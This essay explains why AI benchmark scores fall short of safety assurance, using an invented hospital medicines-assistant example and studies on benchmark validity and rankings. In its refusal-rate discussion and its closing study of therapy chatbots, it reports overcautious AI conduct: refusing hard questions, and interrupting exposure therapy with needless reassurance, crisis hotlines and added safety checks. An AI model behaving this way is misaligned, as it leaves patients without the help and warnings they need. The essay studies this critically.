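# Why academic AI evaluations do not amount to safety assurance, and what assurance cases can add

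## What a benchmark reports and what a deployment decision needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers run different models on the same items to get comparable scores. They have built many benchmarks, and *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that covered 210 safety benchmarks. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use and setting. People who deploy, buy, regulate or insure AI systems need assurance, and a benchmark score is often the most readily available evidence.

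Benchmark scores already influence deployment decisions. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that benchmark results appear in companies' criteria for releasing models, in marketing material, in procurement guidelines and in public policy debate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that in safety-sensitive settings scores can become "de facto deployment justifications". In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

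### How a benchmark produces a score

In a benchmark for language models, each item is usually a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a small task. The evaluator sends it to the model, records the output and applies the scoring rule. For a multiple-choice question, the rule can be as simple as checking whether the model chose the correct letter. For free text, a person or a second language model grades the answer against written criteria. Safety benchmarks work the same way, but their items present risky situations, such as a request for something harmful or an invitation to repeat a stereotype.

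The marks then become one number. If the model gets a mark x of 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, and the benchmark has n items, the score is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

which is the proportion of acceptable outputs. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by this number. The ranking makes sense only because every model faced the same items under the same rule.

Even a simple accuracy score can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them in a statistical publication from February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the evaluator has seen only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ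 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same average score can also result from quite different patterns of failure. NIST looked at two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables of data, and judgements of whether a piece of reasoning is valid. On the table problems, failures were more concentrated on particular questions. On the reasoning problems, the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Someone running a service could block a topic on which a model reliably fails, but failures that come and go on the same question are much harder to block.

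Benchmarks are popular partly because they cost little compared with a trial with real users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

### Other ways to evaluate a system

The term "evaluation" covers any systematic test of an AI system, including benchmarks, red-teaming, user trials and field studies. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the system misbehave. In user trials and field studies, an evaluator observes people using the system for something like its real purpose.

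NIST (2025) ran three of these methods side by side in a pilot. One of the applications was a meal planner. For the fixed-prompt test, NIST sent it eight prepared requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers then tried to make the planner produce recipes with forbidden ingredients, and field testers planned a meal around their own dietary restrictions or preferences. NIST combined the judgements into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It did the same for a travel planner, which got five fixed prompts.

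| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

The meal planner looked worst under fixed prompts, and the travel planner looked best under them. This was a pilot with a handful of prompts, and the three columns draw on partly different questions, so the sizes of the gaps mean little. The order is more reliable, because it also appears on a question that NIST's annotators answered for all three methods, which was whether the application broke its own rules about what to tell the user. On that question, the meal planner scored 5.33, 4.24 and 2.50, and the travel planner scored 3.00, 3.87 and 3.42. The overall score also depends on how the three results are combined. NIST's overall figure for the meal planner, 6.30, matches the worst of its three results, while a plain average would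 have given about 4.2.

After these tests, the operator, or sometimes a regulator, monitors the system in use by recording what it does with real users and collecting reports of harm. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where some side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a product reaches the public. An American database of vaccine reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Companies that build AI products also rely on this kind of evidence. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming, user logs and user feedback.

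### The model and the system around it

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A hospital is considering a language-model assistant that would answer discharged patients' questions about their medicines, handling 2,000 conversations a day. The vendor reports that the assistant gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 benchmark questions.

The word "assistant" can refer to a model or a system. A model is the computer program that takes in text and produces text. A system is one or more models joined to other components so that people can use them. In the hospital's system, these components might include the vendor's standing instructions to the model, a database of medicines that the model searches, a filter on its answers, a rule for passing a patient to a pharmacist, and the page on which the patient types. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. According to a recital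 reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface.

A claim about a component can take the place of a claim about the whole system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts one example, the dispute over Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that the recognition algorithm and the database were separate components, so the algorithm itself was neutral. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws differ.

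The hospital also has to find out whether the vendor ran its 1,000 questions on the model alone or on the complete assistant, with the database, the filter and the handover rule switched on. Results for one may not hold for the other, because a filter might stop a dangerous answer that the model would have given, and an out-of-date database might cause one that the model alone would have avoided.

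### Hazard, risk and the people who decide

A hazard is a potential source of harm. One hazard here is that the assistant tells a patient on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is fine for a headache, when the combination can cause serious bleeding. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the AI Act defines it the same way on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. An assistant that is often wrong about whether to take a tablet with food may carry less risk than one that, in rare cases, gives the wrong insulin dose. A plain error rate ignores severity, so it would rank the first assistant as riskier.

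Safeguards lower a risk but usually do not remove it. Someone must accept or refuse the risk that remains, called the residual risk. In the example, that could be the hospital's medical director, who would have to decide whether the benefit to patients justifies the dangerous answers the safeguards will miss.

Several kinds of practitioner make decisions like this one:

- Deployers put a system to use. The AI Act, as Digital Policy Alert reprints it, applies the word to any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, so the hospital would be one.
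- Product safety teams work for the vendor and decide whether a version is fit to release, and with which safeguards.
- Buyers choose between products and write the conditions of purchase.
- Auditors check whether an organisation or a system complies with a standard or a policy.
- Regulators decide what may go on the market and what proof its makers owe.

A hospital in England cannot rely on its vendor's risk assessment alone. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes two standards for digital technology in the health service, one for developers and one for adopters, and both must do a risk assessment. Guidance from NHS England entitles the adopting organisation to see the manufacturer's account of the risks it identified, the controls it built in and any controls it passes on to the hospital. The adopters' standard took effect in July 2018 and,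 according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), was under review in a consultation that ran until 11 September 2026.

Technical guidance on benchmarks gives deployers limited help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, has published a best-practice document on automated evaluations, but its scope excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, which is most of a deployer's job.

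### What the hospital has to find out

A result of zero dangerous answers in 1,000 questions leaves out most of what the hospital has to know.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy the assistant needs to know which harms the figure covers. The vendor labeled answers "dangerous" under some rule, which presumably counts a wrong dose. It is less clear whether the rule counts an answer that reassures a patient who ought to call an ambulance, or an accurate answer that a tired patient will misread. A rule that counts only dangerous statements would also give a perfect score to an assistant that refuses every hard question, including one from a patient who needs to be told to stop taking a drug that day.

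An overall score can be excellent even when the failures fall on one group of patients. People leaving hospital may be old or pregnant, have poor eyesight, or take ten medicines at once. Some have failing kidneys, which changes the safe dose of many drugs. Some will write in their second language or have a relative write for them.

The hospital needs an estimate of how often each serious harm would occur per conversation, and of how uncertain that rate is. The vendor counted individual questions, but a conversation may contain several questions that build on one another. With 2,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen about every five days.

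The rate also depends on the safeguards in place. If a pharmacist reviews doubtful answers only during office hours, the assistant poses a different risk at night than it does during the day. The hospital needs to know which arrangement the vendor tested and whether its own staff can reproduce it.

Finally, any answer will go out of date as the vendor updates the model, drug agencies issue new warnings, and patients ask new questions. The benchmark will also go out of date. Software libraries use version numbers and notices so that users know when to stop relying on an old release, but Li and colleagues observe that benchmarks have no similar system. A hospital could easily cite a score long after the conditions behind it had changed.

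The vendor's test still has some value, but a buyer can ask for a better one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The hospital could write questions from its own discharge records and have its pharmacists grade the answers. It would still have to infer from a finite test how the service would perform in daily use.

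### From "passed the test" to "safe to use"

From the vendor's result on 1,000 benchmark questions, the hospital wants to conclude that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about medicines from the hospital's own patients. This inference depends on four premises.

1. The score measures safety. When the scoring rule passes an answer, a patient could act on that answer without serious harm.
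2. The test items resemble use. The 1,000 questions are like the ones that discharged patients will ask, in subject, in wording and in how often each sort comes up.
3. The vendor tested enough to bound rare failures. No dangerous answer in 1,000 questions sets a ceiling on the rate of dangerous answers, and the ceiling is low enough for 2,000 conversations a day.
4. Behaviour under test persists outside it. The assistant treats a patient's question as it treated the vendor's.

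The inference needs all four premises. If one is false, the vendor's report is still true but no longer supports the conclusion. Time is not listed separately because a new version of the model or a new group of patients can make any of the four false. Even a hospital that accepts every premise has only an estimate of how often the assistant will fail. Someone at the hospital still has to judge whether the residual risk to patients is acceptable given the benefits, and answer for that judgement.

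Safety engineers present this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, they call it a safety case.

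## Comparing models and certifying a system

A benchmark score can be used as a relative score, to choose the better of several models, or as an absolute score, to decide whether one particular system is good enough. Suppose a rival vendor's assistant gave 20 dangerous answers to the same 1,000 questions on which the hospital's candidate gave none. The hospital would have a good reason to prefer its candidate, but it would still not know whether the candidate was safe enough to talk to patients.

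### The compass and the certificate

In *Compass and certificate* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Koyejo likens the relative use of benchmarks to a compass, which only has to point researchers towards better models, and the absolute use to a certificate, which has to justify trust in a system. Koyejo thinks that people who argue about benchmarks often talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. Critics who say that a high score certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting are objecting to the absolute use. Researchers who reply that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress are defending the relative use, so both can be right.

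The essay sorts the uses of a score by who acts on it and how they read it. In the hospital example, the grid looks like this:

| Who acts on the score | Reads it as a direction | Reads it as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Does the new version give fewer dangerous answers than the old one? | Does this version meet our limit for release? |
| The hospital | Which assistant ranks highest? | Is this assistant safe enough for our patients? |

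An evaluation result can mislead when someone reuses it for a new purpose without checking that it suits that purpose. The vendor's engineers may have written their 1,000 questions to catch mistakes introduced by a new version. Even an unrepresentative set can do that, as long as its flaws affect both versions about equally. If the sales team then puts the result in a brochure, the hospital will read it as a measure of the system's absolute performance, and the flaws will no longer cancel out.

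Evaluators of school teaching already had names for a similar distinction. In 1967 Michael Scriven coined "formative evaluation" for judging something during its development in order to improve it, and "summative evaluation" for judging the finished thing. According to Johnson and Dick's *Evaluation in Instructional Design* (2012), he was responding to studies that compared students on traditional curricula with students on new ones, whose textbooks and teaching methods had cost millions of dollars. Some results were ambiguous, but many students on the new curricula had clearly learned very little. Scriven and others thought that someone should have discovered the problems sooner.

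Those textbook studies were summative but compared one curriculum with another, so the two distinctions do not match exactly. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of Scriven's essay, discusses comparative and non-comparative evaluation in a separate section from the formative and summative roles. Koyejo makes a similar allowance. Formative evaluators usually work inside the team and look for a direction, and summative evaluators usually stand outside it and need a level, but the purpose of an evaluation determines which kind it is.

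### What practitioners do with scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The product group included a nurse, several engineers and a venture capitalist. The team held the interviews by video in September 2024, allowed 45 to 60 minutes for each, and sorted 521 transcript passages into themes. Koyejo is one of the study's nine authors, so the essay and the study are not independent support for each other.

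People in all three settings used benchmarks to compare models. They differed on whether a better score was enough:

- In research, it usually was. One team lead said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.
- In product work, a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. A research scientist said he got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model launchable on that basis, because nobody can know in advance how people will use it.
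- In policy, a research scientist said that he needed to know what a model can do in absolute terms, which is much harder to measure than which of two models does better.

An AI engineer illustrated the difficulty with a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm could accept that, or wait for 95% or 99%. If human lawyers scored 60%, the same models would look very good. The standard for what is good enough has to come from outside the benchmark. The hospital, for instance, would need to know how often its own pharmacists make a dangerous mistake when patients phone with the same questions.

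Hardy and colleagues found that a bad result was more likely to rule a model out than a good result was to rule it in. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" to a project. If the hospital's candidate had told a test patient to double an insulin dose for no reason, the hospital could have rejected it without working out how typical the question was. A clean result needs much more support, because the hospital has to generalize from it to all the questions that weren't in the test.

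The interviews suggest that benchmark results do sometimes decide things. The researchers labelled 18 passages as being about comparing models and only three as being about whether to deploy one, but they labelled ten as describing a decision made directly from a benchmark result. These are counts of passages, and one interviewee can supply several. The sample also leans towards people whom the researchers or earlier interviewees already knew, 16 of the 19 were men, and few had rejected benchmarks altogether. The researchers acknowledge that people describing their own work may want to appear competent, which could be a reason to exaggerate how much they look beyond the leaderboard.

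Li and colleagues put similar questions to five developers of safety benchmarks, whom they interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The developers hoped that others would use their benchmarks to guide progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone was using them. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether model developers or startups had adopted it. With no feedback, he saw little reason to maintain it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark.

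The industry developers did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions either. They relied on internal evaluations that changed along with their users and products. One developer complained that companies publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", and another worried that good scores give developers a false sense of safety.

Five interviews can establish that this happens and suggest why, but not how common it is. If half of all industry developers used published benchmarks for safety decisions, a random sample of four would still include none of them one time in sixteen. This sample was not random, since it came mainly from the researchers' professional contacts and from replies to social media posts. Still, people who build benchmarks have a reason to speak well of them, so their use of other methods is stronger evidence than a sceptic's would be.

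### Why a ranking can outlast its scores

Researchers have good grounds for trusting benchmarks to compare models, and some of the best evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been testing programs on the same part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. They had reason to fear that their programs had become good at those photographs and little else. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images in the same way as the old one. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions.

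Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. These are five of them:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

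Either test would have been enough to choose a better model than AlexNet, but a buyer who required 80% accuracy would have approved the top models on the old test and rejected every model on the new one.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, the second measures any difference between the two populations, and the third measures the effect of chance in drawing the new sample.

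Luck was too small to matter, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point either way at 95% confidence. Fitting to the old test was an unlikely explanation too. Researchers had had more chances to tune the later models to it, so those models should have lost the most on the new one. They lost slightly less. The scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

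Each point that a model had gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation for the lower scores was the images. The new ones were slightly harder, and when the team kept only the easiest candidates, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level. So the level depended on small choices in how people had picked the photographs, even though the team had tried hard to copy the original procedure. A buyer would be unlikely to ask about such choices.

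The ranking was less stable at the top, where PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart and swapped places. This matters because buyers usually choose among a few leading products. The experiment also didn't test the models on a different task, since both sets used the same labels and the same kind of photograph.

### When rankings fail

Language models vary much more in how their training prepares them for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a practice they call training on the test task. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to a model's training material, or choose the material by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. They do not regard this as cheating. It also differs from letting the test items themselves leak into training. Similarly, a student who practises multiple-choice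 papers has an advantage without having seen the exam.

They took 56 models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, since around that time developers' reports began to mention such practices. Then they compared the groups on two popular benchmarks, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning in several steps. Larger training runs usually produce better scores, so they adjusted for computing power with the equation

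A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models. Fitting the equation to the data gives α, c and θ, and ε is noise.

The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra examples of similar tasks, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

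The extra training may have erased every difference between the models, including real ones. To test their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reversed the experiment and gave practice to only some of the older models. Those models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than their counterparts without the practice, similar to the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage until the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. A model that had memorised leaked questions would not need a particular format to do well, so this suggests that the advantage came from practice with the format.

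Preparation is worth paying for if the vendor prepared the model for the buyer's own task. A hospital gains much more from an assistant that has practised explaining doses to anxious patients than from one that has practised answering multiple-choice questions, because patients don't ask questions in that format.

Rankings also depend on which benchmark one picks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ. For two rankings without ties,

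τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so τ is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree. The average for the models as released was 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means that two benchmarks put about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Equal practice on each benchmark raised the average to 0.76, or about one pair in eight.

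Two of the 24 benchmarks, MedMCQA and HeadQA, cover medicine. The τ between their rankings of the models as released was 0.62, which means they ranked nearly one pair of models in five in opposite orders. Two hospitals could easily have favoured different models if each had consulted only one of these benchmarks and they had not picked the same one.

Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures may not apply to the largest systems. The study also shares two authors with the work on training for the test task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GSM8K and a second mathematics benchmark, using a method that equalises familiarity with the task without a set of practice examples.

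Testing models after equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how good each model could become after adaptation. The hospital is buying a finished product, so it needs a test of the model as released, which Zhang and colleagues say is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

### Private tests

If public benchmarks are a poor guide to a particular use, a company can write its own. Many of the product and policy workers Hardy and colleagues interviewed were doing this. One research scientist could not use public safety benchmarks because his company defined safety through its own policy. An AI engineer building tests for specific industries kept the data secret and made sure model providers would not retain it or train on it.

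Secrecy keeps the questions out of future training data, but it also prevents outsiders from examining them. Li and colleagues point out that companies seldom share their internal tests or open them to outside scrutiny. When a vendor tells the hospital that its private test is excellent, the hospital has to take the vendor's word for it. The hospital can't see whether the questions were hard, who decided what counted as dangerous, or how many earlier versions failed before one passed.

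The product and policy workers often found even benchmarks built inside their own organisations inadequate for substantive decisions, and people in all three settings wanted human testers as well as benchmarks.

Part of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny is avoidable. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish general descriptions of how they evaluate safety, which need not reveal the test items. The hospital could learn from such a description who wrote the questions, which kinds of patient they covered and what the graders counted as a failure. It would still have to trust the grading, unless the vendor let the hospital's pharmacists or another outsider mark a sample of the answers.

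### Why a regulator needs stronger evidence

A product team that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on a small scale, and so could the hospital. It might start with one ward and have a pharmacist read every answer before the patient sees it. If the assistant did badly, the pharmacist would catch most of the dangerous answers and the hospital could end the trial.

Koyejo argues that a regulator can't avoid the problem in the same way. Many of its tools, such as audits, recalls and liability, often work only after a system is in use. To act earlier, it generally has to ask for public, standardised evidence, which private trial and error does not produce. It also has to specify what counts as a pass, which gives every company selling a product a reason to aim for that mark, whether or not the product becomes safer.

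Mistakes also affect different people. A vendor whose engineers misread a score during development may waste a round of training at its own expense, but when a regulator approves an unsafe assistant, the harm falls on patients, who had no part in the test. For these reasons, Koyejo thinks a regulator needs evidence that it can compare across products, that outsiders can challenge, and that companies can't easily game. Without such evidence, the regulator needs ways to keep deployment limited and reversible.

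The essay argues this without data on how regulators decide. The argument also needs a qualification, because a regulator can require someone else to run a pilot. Drug regulators, for example, require manufacturers to run clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale. But the regulator then relies on a trial run by a company that wants approval, so it needs rules about how the company designs the trial and what it must report.

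Certificates exist in some regulated fields, and Koyejo gives medical devices and aviation as examples. There is no general certificate yet for AI systems that people can ask almost anything. It would have to be as standardised as a benchmark and also predict how a system behaves where people use it.

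## Validity: whether a safety score measures safety

The hospital's argument starts from the premise that the vendor's score measures safety. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A construct is a property that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs, and the safety of a medicines assistant is one too.

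Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. When people grade answers, the usual concern is inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters give the same answer the same label. A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the vendor told three graders to pass any answer that advises the patient to consult a doctor. They would agree almost every time, and they would all pass an answer that told a patient to double her dose of blood thinner and consult a doctor if she had questions. It is much harder for a test to be valid without being reliable, because if graders can't agree on which answers are dangerous, the number of dangerous answers they report depends mainly on who the graders are.

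### From "safe" to a refusal rate

Nobody can observe safety itself in a test, so developers observe something else that they expect to go along with it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which developers turn the idea of safety into prompts and then turn the model's outputs into a score. One common score is the refusal rate, the share of risky requests that a model declines to answer. Often a second language model, the automated grader, decides what counts as a refusal. Getting from "safe" to that rate takes at least five substitutions:

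| What the hospital wants to know | What the developer uses instead | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether patients come to harm | A definition of a dangerous answer | The definition leaves out answers that fail to mention a danger |
| How the assistant handles every such danger | A set of prompts | Each prompt is a single question, but some dangers build up over a conversation |
| Whether the assistant's reply is dangerous | Whether the assistant refused | A refusal can leave a patient without a warning she needs |
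| Whether an expert would call it a refusal | An automated grader's label | The grader sees an apology and misses the dose that follows it |
| How much harm the failures would cause | The proportion of passes | A fatal mistake counts the same as a trivial one |

Test prompts can differ greatly from real use even when their subject seems relevant. Yu and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A doctor has told someone about two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model must say which one has had healthy habits. Real questions to a medical assistant include symptoms, prescriptions and a medical history, and people seldom ask it to compare two strangers.

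When a test finds no dangerous answers, the result depends heavily on the grader. Suppose the grader misses one dangerous answer in five. If its misses were independent, the chance of it missing three out of three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, so a result of zero would be good evidence that hardly any answers were dangerous. But the grader and the assistant are both language models, so they may make the same mistakes. If both treat ibuprofen as safe for someone on a blood thinner, the grader will pass every answer that recommends it to such a person, however many questions the vendor adds.

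The last substitution is also easy to overlook. Yu and colleagues point out that when a score for toxic language falls from 0.48 to 0.23, it doesn't necessarily mean that users' exposure to harm has halved, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

To see how developers handle these problems, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the papers of major AI conferences and a preprint library for titles and abstracts that combined "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts and kept the papers that introduced a safety benchmark. Two researchers coded ten benchmarks as a trial and compared their labels. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each entry. After 160 benchmarks the team stopped finding new patterns, but they continued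 to 210 to confirm this.

They sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and defined in advance | 170 | Toxic language in response to established prompts |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | New tricks for getting a model to break its rules |
| Understood elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Worse performance on inputs unlike the training data |
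| Unforeseen | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

The size of the first group is not necessarily a fault. A fixed set of questions suits known risks, and nobody can write questions about a danger that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues still want benchmarks to explore more, for instance by having language models generate new tests. A hospital might prefer to leave that exploration to red-teamers. Either way, it needs to know which risks a benchmark leaves out, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify them.

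The scoring rules were mostly crude. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on the developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or had no stated basis.

The basis for the weights matters because changing the weights can change which system looks safer. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to help turn four levels of severity into weights, and arrived at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If one assistant makes five mistakes at the second level and another makes one at the highest, their totals are 0.5 and 1, so the second looks worse. With evenly spaced weights of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the totals are about 1.7 and 1, so the first looks worse.

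Two other findings from the review are relevant to the hospital's case: 143 benchmarks (68%) tested only isolated, single-turn exchanges, and only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative. An obscure benchmark counts as much as one that every large company reports, so the counts are a better guide to what researchers have published than to what companies use. But the gaps are wide enough that moderate coding errors would not change the overall pattern.

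### When raters disagree about harm

The hospital's own pharmacists would not always agree on how to grade the assistant's answers. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer who had built a mental-health benchmark at a university, and he said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field. To improve agreement, he held training sessions and group discussions for his expert raters and had them label the material in several rounds.

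He was treating disagreement as an error to reduce. An industry developer in the same study took a similar view, calling reliability a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for validity. The developer had found poor agreement between raters even in some of the most cited image-labelling benchmarks, where the right answer is usually easy to check.

Another developer thought that disagreement about safety often reflects a real difference in what people count as harm. Stereotypes that people recognise in a Western country may not be the ones that matter elsewhere, so she wanted benchmarks to capture the range of opinion. Yu and colleagues cite a study that gives this view some support. When people rated identical exchanges with a language model, men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and ratings also differed by race and politics. Carelessness alone would not produce these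 differences between groups, although a whole group can still share a mistake.

Disagreement between graders can reflect a mistake or a difference in judgment, depending on the question. Suppose two pharmacists disagree about whether the dose in an answer exceeds the daily maximum for paracetamol. At least one is wrong, and they can look up the limit. Now suppose they disagree about whether the assistant should mention a rare side effect to a frightened patient who may stop taking his tablets. They may know the same facts but weigh the two dangers differently. The hospital ought to make that choice openly and write it into the grading rules, because a majority vote would hide it in the score.

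Group discussion has a similar drawback. Raters may agree afterwards because they learned something or because junior raters deferred to a senior colleague. Developers can also raise agreement by dropping disputed items, which Li and colleagues describe as common. The hospital would then learn little about how the assistant handles borderline cases, because only the items everyone agrees on would remain.

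### When a cautious answer is bad therapy

In some kinds of care, the reply that looks safest to an outsider is a mistake. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) examines prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the treatment's central exercise, the patient relives a traumatic memory aloud while the therapist keeps the patient's attention on it, and the patient learns that the distress is survivable. A therapist who soothes the patient, or draws attention back to the room, interrupts the exercise and reinforces the habit of avoidance that the treatment is meant to break.

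The researchers took 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations and had four language models reply as the therapist. Three other models graded each reply on six points, giving about 3,000 judgements. In one conversation, a patient relives a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. In the reference reply, the therapist only asks for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 122B instead reminded the patient that the room was safe and suggested slow breathing.

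Most of the moments, 175 of them, belonged to a category just short of an acute crisis. These are the average marks there, where 1 is best:

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Appropriate therapy | Followed the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

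An evaluator who graded only warmth would have rated the first three models equally. The graders also flagged 274 replies that inappropriately brought up crisis hotlines or emergency services during the exercise. Gemini wrote 139 of these and Sonnet two. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. It told one patient, who was recalling a hostage situation, to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

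The scores were even lower when a patient was at imminent risk. But there were only six such moments, and the paper reports two different scores for Sonnet's therapy in them, 0.72 and 0.33.

Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward a model for cautious and reassuring behaviour. They argue that the same replies would do well on standard safety benchmarks. If so, a developer could improve a model's safety score while making it a worse therapist. But the researchers did not run the models on those benchmarks or compare them with versions that lacked the training. One of their results also complicates the explanation. Sonnet used the phrase "you are safe", which this therapy rules out, in 34% of its replies and still got the best marks, while GPT-OSS used it in less than 2% and got the worst.

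A second experiment used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a client learns to challenge an unhelpful thought. All four models scored at least 0.93 overall on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then wrote 29 harder versions by adding signs of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. They describe the results as a replication, but the models that did poorly were not the same ones as in the exposure therapy experiment. Qwen and Gemini, which had done poorly there, hardly changed. GPT-OSS fell to 0.74 because it left many exercises unfinished. Sonnet fell from 0.96 to 0.84, largely because it often finished the exercise and then added a check on the client's safety.

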